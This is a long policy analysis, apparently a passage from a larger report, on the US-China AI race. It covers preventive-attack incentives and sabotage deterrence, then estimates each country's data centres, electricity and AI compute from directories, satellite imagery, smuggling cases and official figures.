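A *security dilemma* arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make a rival less safe. The rival arms in response, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects that racing to build human-level AI makes opponents more likely to race too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when preparations for the two look alike. AI hacking comes close to meeting both conditions, because the same model can fix software flaws or exploit them, and defenders are slow to install fixes.

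Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects themselves. This would be *preventive action*, an attack made now to avoid being in a weaker position later. A simple condition shows when it would tempt the follower:

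chance of domination × chance that the attack prevents it × loss from domination > cost of the attack

Suppose the follower would lose 100 if the leader dominated it and 15 by attacking, and an attack had a 50% chance of preventing domination. If the follower sees a 20% chance of domination, attacking would avert an expected loss of 10, which is less than 15, so it holds back. At 40%, the expected loss averted rises to 20, so it attacks. The leader can try to make domination look less likely, threaten heavier retaliation or protect its data centres. But protecting them could backfire if the follower decided to strike before the protection was in place.

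In the best-known attacks on a rival's technology, stronger states attacked weaker ones. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. A closer parallel for China is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, after an American oil embargo and naval build-up had convinced Japanese leaders that their position would only get worse. But unlike Japan in 1941, China would face the threat of nuclear retaliation.

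China has not behaved like a country that thinks it is running out of time to act. Alexander argues that its leaders expect to need ten years to catch up in chips, and that they would not accept an American lead of one or two years so calmly if they believed in superintelligence. Beijing's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip fit this view, because a government that expected a decisive defeat within two years would probably take every chip it could get.

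A milder worry is that a very large US lead would make China work harder to catch up, and some people favour selling China chips for that reason. Alexander finds this argument too clever, and notes that people who want a modest lead can't consistently oppose safety rules on the grounds that the rules might shrink it.

The follower could also respond by deploying AI before it is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, suggests that a weak or only moderately hostile follower will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This finding is less reassuring if the follower is capable and the two countries are bitter enemies.

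Fear of AI itself might restrain both countries, but race models differ on this. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who fear coming second keep racing however large the possible disaster, because holding back does little for a state if its rival can cause the same disaster anyway. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to stop. According to The New Indian Express, their model includes a case in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In that case, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of losing control of AI, and cutting off its chips does not increase that fear.

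### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens other states because success would let the rival dominate them and a loss of control would endanger everyone. Other states therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres.

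If every great power expects this, none gains by rushing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

One objection is that a state can't reliably see what it is supposed to deter. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A Chinese intelligence agency would have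 to make a similar judgement with far less information before deciding whether to attack.

Red lines are also hard to draw because AI improves in many small steps rather than through unmistakable events like a nuclear test. If the line is vague, the leading country may cross it without realising, or the country behind may wrongly think it has been crossed. If the line is exact, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, a developer can stay just below it and improve its algorithms instead.

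Defenders of the idea can reply that spies see more than satellites do, and that a leader unsure what would trigger an attack may stay well short of it. This reply is plausible for bombing, which everyone would notice, but less so for covert sabotage, because a company that mistakes an attack for an ordinary software fault learns nothing from it. Sabotage may also achieve little if the company has copies of its model elsewhere.

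### How large a lead would be enough

Several people told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, during a trip to Washington that tougher controls on chips and distillation would give the United States a large enough lead to feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large that lead had to be, nobody she spoke to had a clear answer, she reported in December 2026, and the policies they favoured implied "the larger, the better".

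Qian thinks evidence of an American lead does not reassure people because they start worrying about something the tests don't measure. Many are still reacting to DeepSeek's unexpected success. They accept that Chinese models score lower, but suspect that China has a hidden advantage or will win through its engineers, data or factories. Qian also thinks they often mistake official ambitions for achievements and treat a few striking examples as typical.

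She answers some of these worries with figures. Some star researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and developers in both countries train on much the same material, which counts against the claim that China has more data. Such figures rarely settle the matter, because someone who drops one worry can raise another.

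Qian's conversations were informal, and some of the unease she heard is reasonable. AI that speeds up its own development could change the gap quickly, so a careful official would want a margin. But the official could still say how big it should be:

lead needed = planned delay + possible error in the estimated lead + time needed to speed up again

If the delay is 12 months, the error three months and the restart time three months, the target is a lead of 18 months. Officials would argue over every number, but new evidence could change their minds. If the target is simply a bigger lead, no evidence can show that it is time to slow down.

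### The reply from Beijing

Chinese officials answered Amodei's essay within two days. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that the commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony, though Amodei does not speak for the US government. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

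The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure, and accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. His warning closely resembles American warnings about China.

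Like Bessent's remarks, these statements came shortly before the September summit, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. But the objection to Amodei's plan is serious. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind, and the United States would still be restricting China's access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would obviously ask what cooperation on those terms would look like.

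Amodei can answer that China would also benefit from avoiding a disaster, and the two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. For anything more ambitious, Washington would probably have to offer something in return, such as safety research or access to some civilian technology. It can't give much away without risking its lead if that lead is tiny, and it may see no need to if the lead is enormous.

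### When a lead helps and when it provokes

A larger lead makes the situation safer only if the leading country uses the extra time to proceed more carefully. Its government must be able to slow all of its companies together, the safety problems must be solvable in a year or two, and the follower must be too far behind to overtake by skipping safety work.

A larger lead becomes dangerous if the follower expects it to keep growing, believes the leader will use it for coercion and thinks an attack would work now but not later. A secure nuclear deterrent weakens the follower's case for attacking, because a state that can always retaliate can tolerate being behind in AI. If AI began to threaten that deterrent, the follower would be much more tempted to act early.

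The American lead of about seven months is long enough for a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, but probably too short to make China fear imminent domination. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants could allow a much longer slowdown, but it would also look more threatening to China. Chinese officials would then want to know whether American developers were using the time for safety or to build something decisive, and they would have little reason to believe in a slowdown that only Americans could verify.

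## What counts of data centres and their electricity show

On 24 August 2026 two residents of Linn Valley, Kansas, disagreed about AI at a city council meeting. One argued that the United States had to embrace the technology or fall behind China. The other answered that the United States already had more than 5,000 data centres, while China had 449. The numbers are accurate, according to *U.S. vs. China*, a page on the city's website. They come from Cloudscene, a commercial directory that is also the source of the count of 5,427 American and 449 Chinese data centres in Stanford's AI Index. The directory does not measure AI capacity, so its counts do not answer the first resident's argument.

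### What a directory counts

Data-centre directories mostly serve customers who want to rent space for their servers. Their staff typically compile them from operators' websites, announcements and submissions, but a company that keeps a building for its own use has little reason to advertise it. In a count of entries, a local facility that draws a few megawatts adds as much as a campus that draws hundreds.

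Organisations that count data centres don't agree on what a single one is. Baxtel's directory page *Alibaba* lists a two-storey building on Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in northern China, as a separate data centre. Epoch AI counts the whole campus as one, because it groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand within about 10 km of each other.

Cloudscene's totals for August 2026 are also the same as those the AI Index gives for 2025. Developers opened many large sites in between, so the directory is probably slow to record new buildings.

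The directory probably misses many Chinese sites too. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, 184 more than the directory lists for Chinese sites of every size. Chinese operators tend not to publish the specifications of their AI clusters, according to Tom's Hardware, which makes the sites harder for a foreign directory to find and describe.

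The larger problem is that most of the buildings in the directory have little to do with AI. Stanford HAI acknowledges the count's limits, but its list of highlights cites the figure of 5,427 as evidence that the United States leads in "AI data centers". Epoch AI tracks only 99 AI sites worldwide, but estimates in its *Methodology* that they hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

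The American lead is much smaller when only AI computing hubs are counted, at about two to one compared with 12 to one in the directory. Researchers at Oxford University found that American companies ran 87 major AI computing hubs around the world, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025). These totals are based on the operator's nationality, so an American company's hub in Ireland would count as American, and they still count small and large hubs equally. Only 32 countries had any specialised AI data centres.

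Another count for China is far higher than 39. Strider Technologies, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, reported that by mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to Antonio-Vila (2025), in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*. The two organisations wanted the United States to match China's urgency, so they had some reason to count generously. Much of the difference may also come from including data centres that China had announced but not built.

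### Announced, built, operating and busy

Announcements are a poor guide to what has been built. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, his company xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, was the world's first gigawatt training cluster (1 GW is 1,000 MW). ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* reported that satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW. The site came close to a gigawatt in June, about five months after Musk's claim.

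In China the gap between planned and working computing capacity can be much larger. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing infrastructure, but that projects already in operation account for only 7.46% of that sum. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a site it is building there, and the timetable depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028.

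DeepSeek's order would add less computing power than the gigawatt suggests. The financial commentator Shayne Heffernan cites an estimate in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as an H100. If that is right, the 160,000 chips would add about 80,000 H100e, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A finished building may also contain no working chips. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one building was structurally complete by June 2026, but Epoch AI expects it to start operating only in late December, once workers have fitted the servers (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). To tell whether a building has started up, Epoch AI's analysts look for signs that its cooling is on. Satellite cameras often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so spinning fan blades appear with coloured fringes. The analysts also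 look for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

Counts of data centres and their electricity don't show how much the chips inside are used. The evidence that many Chinese chips sit idle is thin. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumed that about 20% of China's installed chips were running at any moment, with a range of 10% to 30%, and that the rest were in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. ChinaTalk based the 20% on conversations and on ranges that other people had proposed, so the figure is an informed guess. The newsletter also assumed that chips already deployed for inference were busy 55% of the time. On those assumptions, most of the idleness comes from chips not yet in regular use.

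Some evidence suggests higher use. Customers had booked all of Shenzhen's first public AI cluster before the city opened a much larger one, with 10,000 Huawei chips, in March 2026. About 50 institutions joined the new cluster, according to Digital Today. But a booking doesn't prove use, and a cluster in one of China's richest technology hubs may not be typical. ChinaTalk's 20% also can't be compared with the 60–80% of power capacity typically drawn by the sites Epoch AI tracks, because the 60–80% figure leaves out chips that are still in boxes.

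### Equal power, unequal compute

Counting megawatts instead of buildings accounts for the size of each site but not the quality of its chips. Horinger has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and about 1,112,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its compute. The table also includes two other Chinese sites, using figures from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

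| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

A megawatt at Horinger supports about 40% as much compute as a megawatt at Colossus 2. Zhangbei has almost exactly the same power as Horinger but well under half the compute, because it uses the weaker H20. The H20 does have fast memory, which H100e doesn't measure, so the last column probably understates how useful Zhangbei is for inference.

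Horinger and Colossus 2 don't represent their countries very well. China has a larger site than Horinger at Ulanqab, which ByteDance may use. It has 50% more compute and could reach 388,000 H100e in 2027. Colossus 2 has nearly 14 times Horinger's compute, but Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that the United States as a whole has received only about seven times as much compute as China since 2022.

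Megawatts also understate how fast computing power at the largest sites is growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute every seven months. At those rates, power grows fourfold in 20 months and compute about sevenfold.

Epoch AI expects the Horinger site's electrical power to double by early 2028 but its compute to rise by only 74%. A new building will hold Ascend 950 chips, and the projections imply that these do less arithmetic per watt than the chips already there.

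### How a satellite image becomes an estimate

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling in high-resolution images, count the units and measure the fans. They then estimate what each unit can do from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

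IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 MW of cooling per tower and 210.5 MW in total. The towers' water capacity, as stated in a permit for the building, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

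If the analysts don't know how many chips a site has, they work it out from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The analysts inferred Horinger's chip types from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the analysis, puts the estimate at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is about 76% as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs alone provide roughly 80,000 H100e.

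Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger also adjusts for server racks that are not in use. The campus has four buildings with heavy cooling, three of them operating, and the four together could support 286 MW. That figure is plausible because the site's substation can supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW. Epoch AI multiplies it by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the surrounding district, to get about 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three now operating. If only half the racks were in use, the 170 MW would fall to about 112 MW.

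The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer. A stock-market filing by xAI's parent, SpaceX, lists blocks of chips whose servers need about 830 MW. Adding 14% for other computer equipment gives 946 MW. Separate calculations give about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the site's gas turbines.

Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Horinger, that means between 121 and 238 MW. Even at the top of this range, with the same mix of chips, the site would have about a tenth of the compute of Colossus 2.

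A mistake about the chips could matter more. The low estimate of compute per megawatt at Horinger rests on an inference about which chips Huawei installed, which can't be confirmed from the cooling equipment. If the site held the same chips as Colossus 2, its 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, and the satellite images might look much the same. That is unlikely at a campus belonging to China's main chip designer, but more plausible at sites whose owners might have bought smuggled chips.

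Estimates from the images can also be wrong. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside. Sites under 100 MW often go unnoticed. Permits help correct such errors in the United States, but they are harder to find in many other countries.

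Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### Electricity as a national advantage

China has added nearly 2,000 GW of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States roughly 200 GW, according to the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Heffernan concludes that energy, more than chips, will decide the contest.

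Some argue that a country with plenty of electricity can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked why China couldn't put four or ten times as many chips together, since energy there is free. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system already does something like this, linking 384 Ascend 910C chips, about five times as many as the comparable Nvidia system. Each chip is only a third as powerful as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to SemiAnalysis, so the whole system is about 1.7 times as powerful as Nvidia's. It also uses more electricity, but that matters less to a buyer with cheap power.

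Huang's answer requires many chips, which China lacks. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes worse AI chips than the United States and still can't make as many. Qian also considers advanced chips and memory the current limit. Heffernan's own numbers support this view for now. By Heffernan's estimate for the end of 2026, running every chip Huawei has produced since 2025 would take up at most about 10% of China's data-centre capacity.

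National totals also overstate how much electricity is available for AI. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, as Qian notes, and wind and solar plants rarely produce their full rated output. For example, the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia has wind farms with a capacity of 420 MW, and its first two phases will need 240 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. But the wind farms produce only about 35–40% of their capacity on average, or 147–168 MW, so the campus needs batteries and another source of electricity for the rest.

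Galaxy is better evidence of how fast and cheaply China can build. The developer, Envision, finished the first 120 MW in less than a year, at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. If that saving covers the buildings and power equipment but not the chips, it would reduce the total cost by about a quarter. Epoch AI puts the usual cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $12 billion is for construction and $26 billion is for servers and networks, so cutting construction costs by four-fifths would save about $10 billion.

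### When power would become the limit

Electricity becomes the limit when a country gets chips faster than it can supply them with power. The United States is much closer to that point than China. The developers of Colossus 2 put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power the site quickly, and shortages have pushed some estimated turbine deliveries back to 2030. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 GW short of the power they need by 2028. But in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, doesn't expect power to hold the United States back and thinks the supply of ASML's chipmaking machines will be the main constraint by 2030.

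By a rough calculation, new AI data centres need a much larger share of new generating capacity in the United States than in China. Stanford HAI's figures imply that the world's AI data centres added about 16 GW of power capacity in 2025. If the United States and China shared this growth in line with their shares of AI compute since 2022, 72% and about 10%, and Chinese chips need two and a half times as much power for the same work, then the United States added about 10 GW for AI and China about 3.5 GW. The US figure is 30% of the generating capacity the country adds in an average year, and the Chinese figure is 1%.

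China would therefore have to install chips about 30 times as fast as it does now before AI took as large a share of its new capacity as it does in the United States. If the amount it installs each year doubled annually from 2025, it would reach that rate in about 2030. Individual sites could run short of electricity sooner, because a distant new power station doesn't help a data centre that lacks a grid connection.

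Such rapid growth would be difficult without foreign chips. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output depends mainly on its supply of fast memory. As Chinese factories make more of this memory, the weakness of each chip will start to become the main limit by 2028. Dan Wang writes that China would have almost every other advantage if it could solve its shortage of compute, but he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Looser export controls would make China's electricity an advantage much sooner, because China could power large numbers of imported chips while some American developers were still waiting for turbines.

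## How much computing power each country has

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to about 20%. They differ partly because they assign chips to countries in different ways. If the American company Oracle owns an Nvidia chip in Malaysia and rents it to the Chinese company ByteDance, the chip counts as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by access. The estimates also leave out different chips and use different units.

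### What an H100-equivalent misses

The H100e measures a chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 runs at about 15% of the H100's peak, so 100 H20s count as 15 H100e. The table applies the same conversion to the main chips that Chinese buyers had acquired by early 2026, using numbers from ChinaTalk.

| Chip | Number acquired | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
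| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |

China bought 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s add less than twice as much to the total. That weighting is reasonable for training, which needs an enormous amount of arithmetic, but not for inference, when a model answers users. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the reply one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Epoch AI explains that the speed of this second stage depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually high bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers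 it arguably better than the H100 at serving users.

If each H20 counted as a full H100 for inference, the 1.5 million H20s would equal 1.5 million H100e instead of 224,000. ChinaTalk's total for China would then rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e.

Taking account of memory and the links between chips would change the American total too. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips probably account for much of the difference, and China can't legally buy most of them. A better measure would therefore count China's H20s for more, but it might not narrow the gap between the two countries.

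The H100e measure probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because it doesn't account for software. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 77% based on its specifications. At 60%, China's 650,000 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

### ChinaTalk's count of chips

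Aqib Zakaria published the fullest public estimate of China's compute in ChinaTalk in April 2026. He added up the compute from every way a Chinese company can get access to AI chips.

| Origin of the compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
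| Rented abroad by remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most reliable part of the estimate of China's computing power. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, and their filings give a good idea of what they sold. From late 2022 Nvidia made special models for China, including the H20, so almost every H20 sold went to a Chinese customer. China's A100s are harder to count because Nvidia sold the same chip all over the world. Zakaria left out the H200 because no orders had been confirmed.

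Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute from Chinese designers. Alibaba's chip business has about 70,500 H100e, Cambricon has 44,000, and seven smaller companies account for the rest. These numbers come largely from company reports, but the conversion to H100e is uncertain. The 904,000 figure does not measure what Chinese factories can make, because it includes chips with foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million such dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls.

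Remote access is the largest part of Zakaria's estimate and the least well supported. He listed known and reported clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, with a range for the size of each. The biggest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, associated with ByteDance and Oracle. He added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, then ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which picks random values for all the uncertain inputs many thousands of times and records the spread of results. The method is sound, but it can't make up for missing information, and none of the four big American cloud companies would tell Zakaria how much of their compute serves Chinese firms when he asked.

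A separate essay, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a ceiling based on the compute left after American AI developers have rented theirs, and the author thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure. The high end of Zakaria's range is seven times the low end for smuggling and three times the low end for remote access, but the remote access range is probably too narrow.

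He also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is unconvincing, because the chips in a training run need fast links to one another, and they can be in Malaysia while the engineers are in Beijing. One reader made the same objection in the comments and suggested that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. A better reason for caution is that the rented chips are scattered among many sites, so a company couldn't use them all for one model.

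Zakaria's range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be right if the four estimates were likely to be all too high or all too low. If their errors are independent, some would cancel out, and the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But this narrower range would still depend on the doubtful range for remote access. Zakaria claims only to be within an order of magnitude.

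### How much smuggling goes unseen

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Zakaria's smuggling figure starts from this estimate. Zakaria counted each chip as an H100, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing power. Correcting for this lowers the 2024 figure to about 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

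For 2025 he ran his own simulation, which gave 240,000 at first. His estimate rose 30%, to 312,000, after US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates this total in two ways, from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the chips reaching users in China, since every smuggled chip must do both.

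The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that. One is the Supermicro case. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Neither case proves that all the chips reached China. The calculation is, in simplified form:

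smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If half of the 300,000 reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is 600,000 H100e. With the same half reaching China, the total rises to 1.5 million if only a tenth is detected and falls below 200,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI bases its central guess of 25% on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those may be reasonable comparisons, but nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Under Epoch AI's full set of assumptions, this method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

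The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 in 2024. Their sales are much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips.

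The two results agree fairly well. They also agree with other researchers' estimates, but these are not fully independent checks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took parts of its dealer model from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

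Smuggling would account for more than half of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025 if the top of Epoch AI's range is correct. If the bottom is correct, smuggling would be a useful supplement, and investigators would already have found most of it. The evidence doesn't rule out either possibility, and the two have very different implications for export controls.

### An estimate from demand

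Nick Corvino, also writing in ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China's AI services need. He calculated that inference uses about 237,000 H100e around the clock. The largest part, about 50,000, serves business customers. For that figure, he assumed that Chinese firms use about 40% as much as American ones. Some 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e.

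Corvino based his training estimate on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raised this by half because he assumed that Chinese companies understate their compute use, then multiplied it to cover the training runs and failed experiments of about 20 organisations. This gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year, which requires 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity.

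With an allowance for quiet hours and spare capacity, these workloads need at least 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that 20% of China's chips were running at any moment, and so estimated that the country has 2.8 million H100e in total.

Corvino and Zakaria compared numbers only after they had finished, but the match is weak confirmation because Corvino's answer depends heavily on the 20% figure. It would be 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%. The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes spare capacity. On his figures, inference uses an average of 237,000 H100e and training about 34,000 (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing their sum by 20% gives only 1.4 million. Zakaria's total could still be right, but then only about a tenth of China's chips would be in use on average.

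The demand estimate is more useful as a minimum. China could hardly run its current AI services with much less than half a million H100e, unless Corvino has badly overestimated how much computing power Chinese businesses, surveillance systems and recommendation algorithms use.

### The Chinese government's figure

China's National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That equals 1,590 exaflops, and one exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. To convert the figure, one has to know what kind of operation it means. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025 that was explicitly in 16-bit arithmetic. If the later figure is too, then:

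1,590,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 petaflops per H100 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so if the government meant 8-bit operations, the total would be only 800,000.

The official figure of 1.6 million probably excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it should be compared with only the part of ChinaTalk's total that is inside China, which is 1.8 million. Epoch AI's figures for legal, domestic and smuggled chips imply about 1.9 million. The similarity of the three figures is some evidence that they are roughly right, but the official total may include older and smaller processors that the other two leave out, and it may miss smuggled chips whose owners don't want to declare them.

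The growth of the official figure is harder to explain. It doubled in six months, from 788 exaflops in June 2025 to 1,590 in December, a gain of about 810,000 H100e. Huawei produced about 800,000 chips in all of 2025, equivalent to at most about 615,000 H100e, and legal sales of the H20 had stopped in April. Other Chinese designers, smuggling and the installation of chips bought earlier could account for some of the rest. The government may also have found or registered machines that already existed. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the market research firm IDC, working with the server maker Inspur, forecast 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, a rise of 87.9%. That implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, 14% below the official number.

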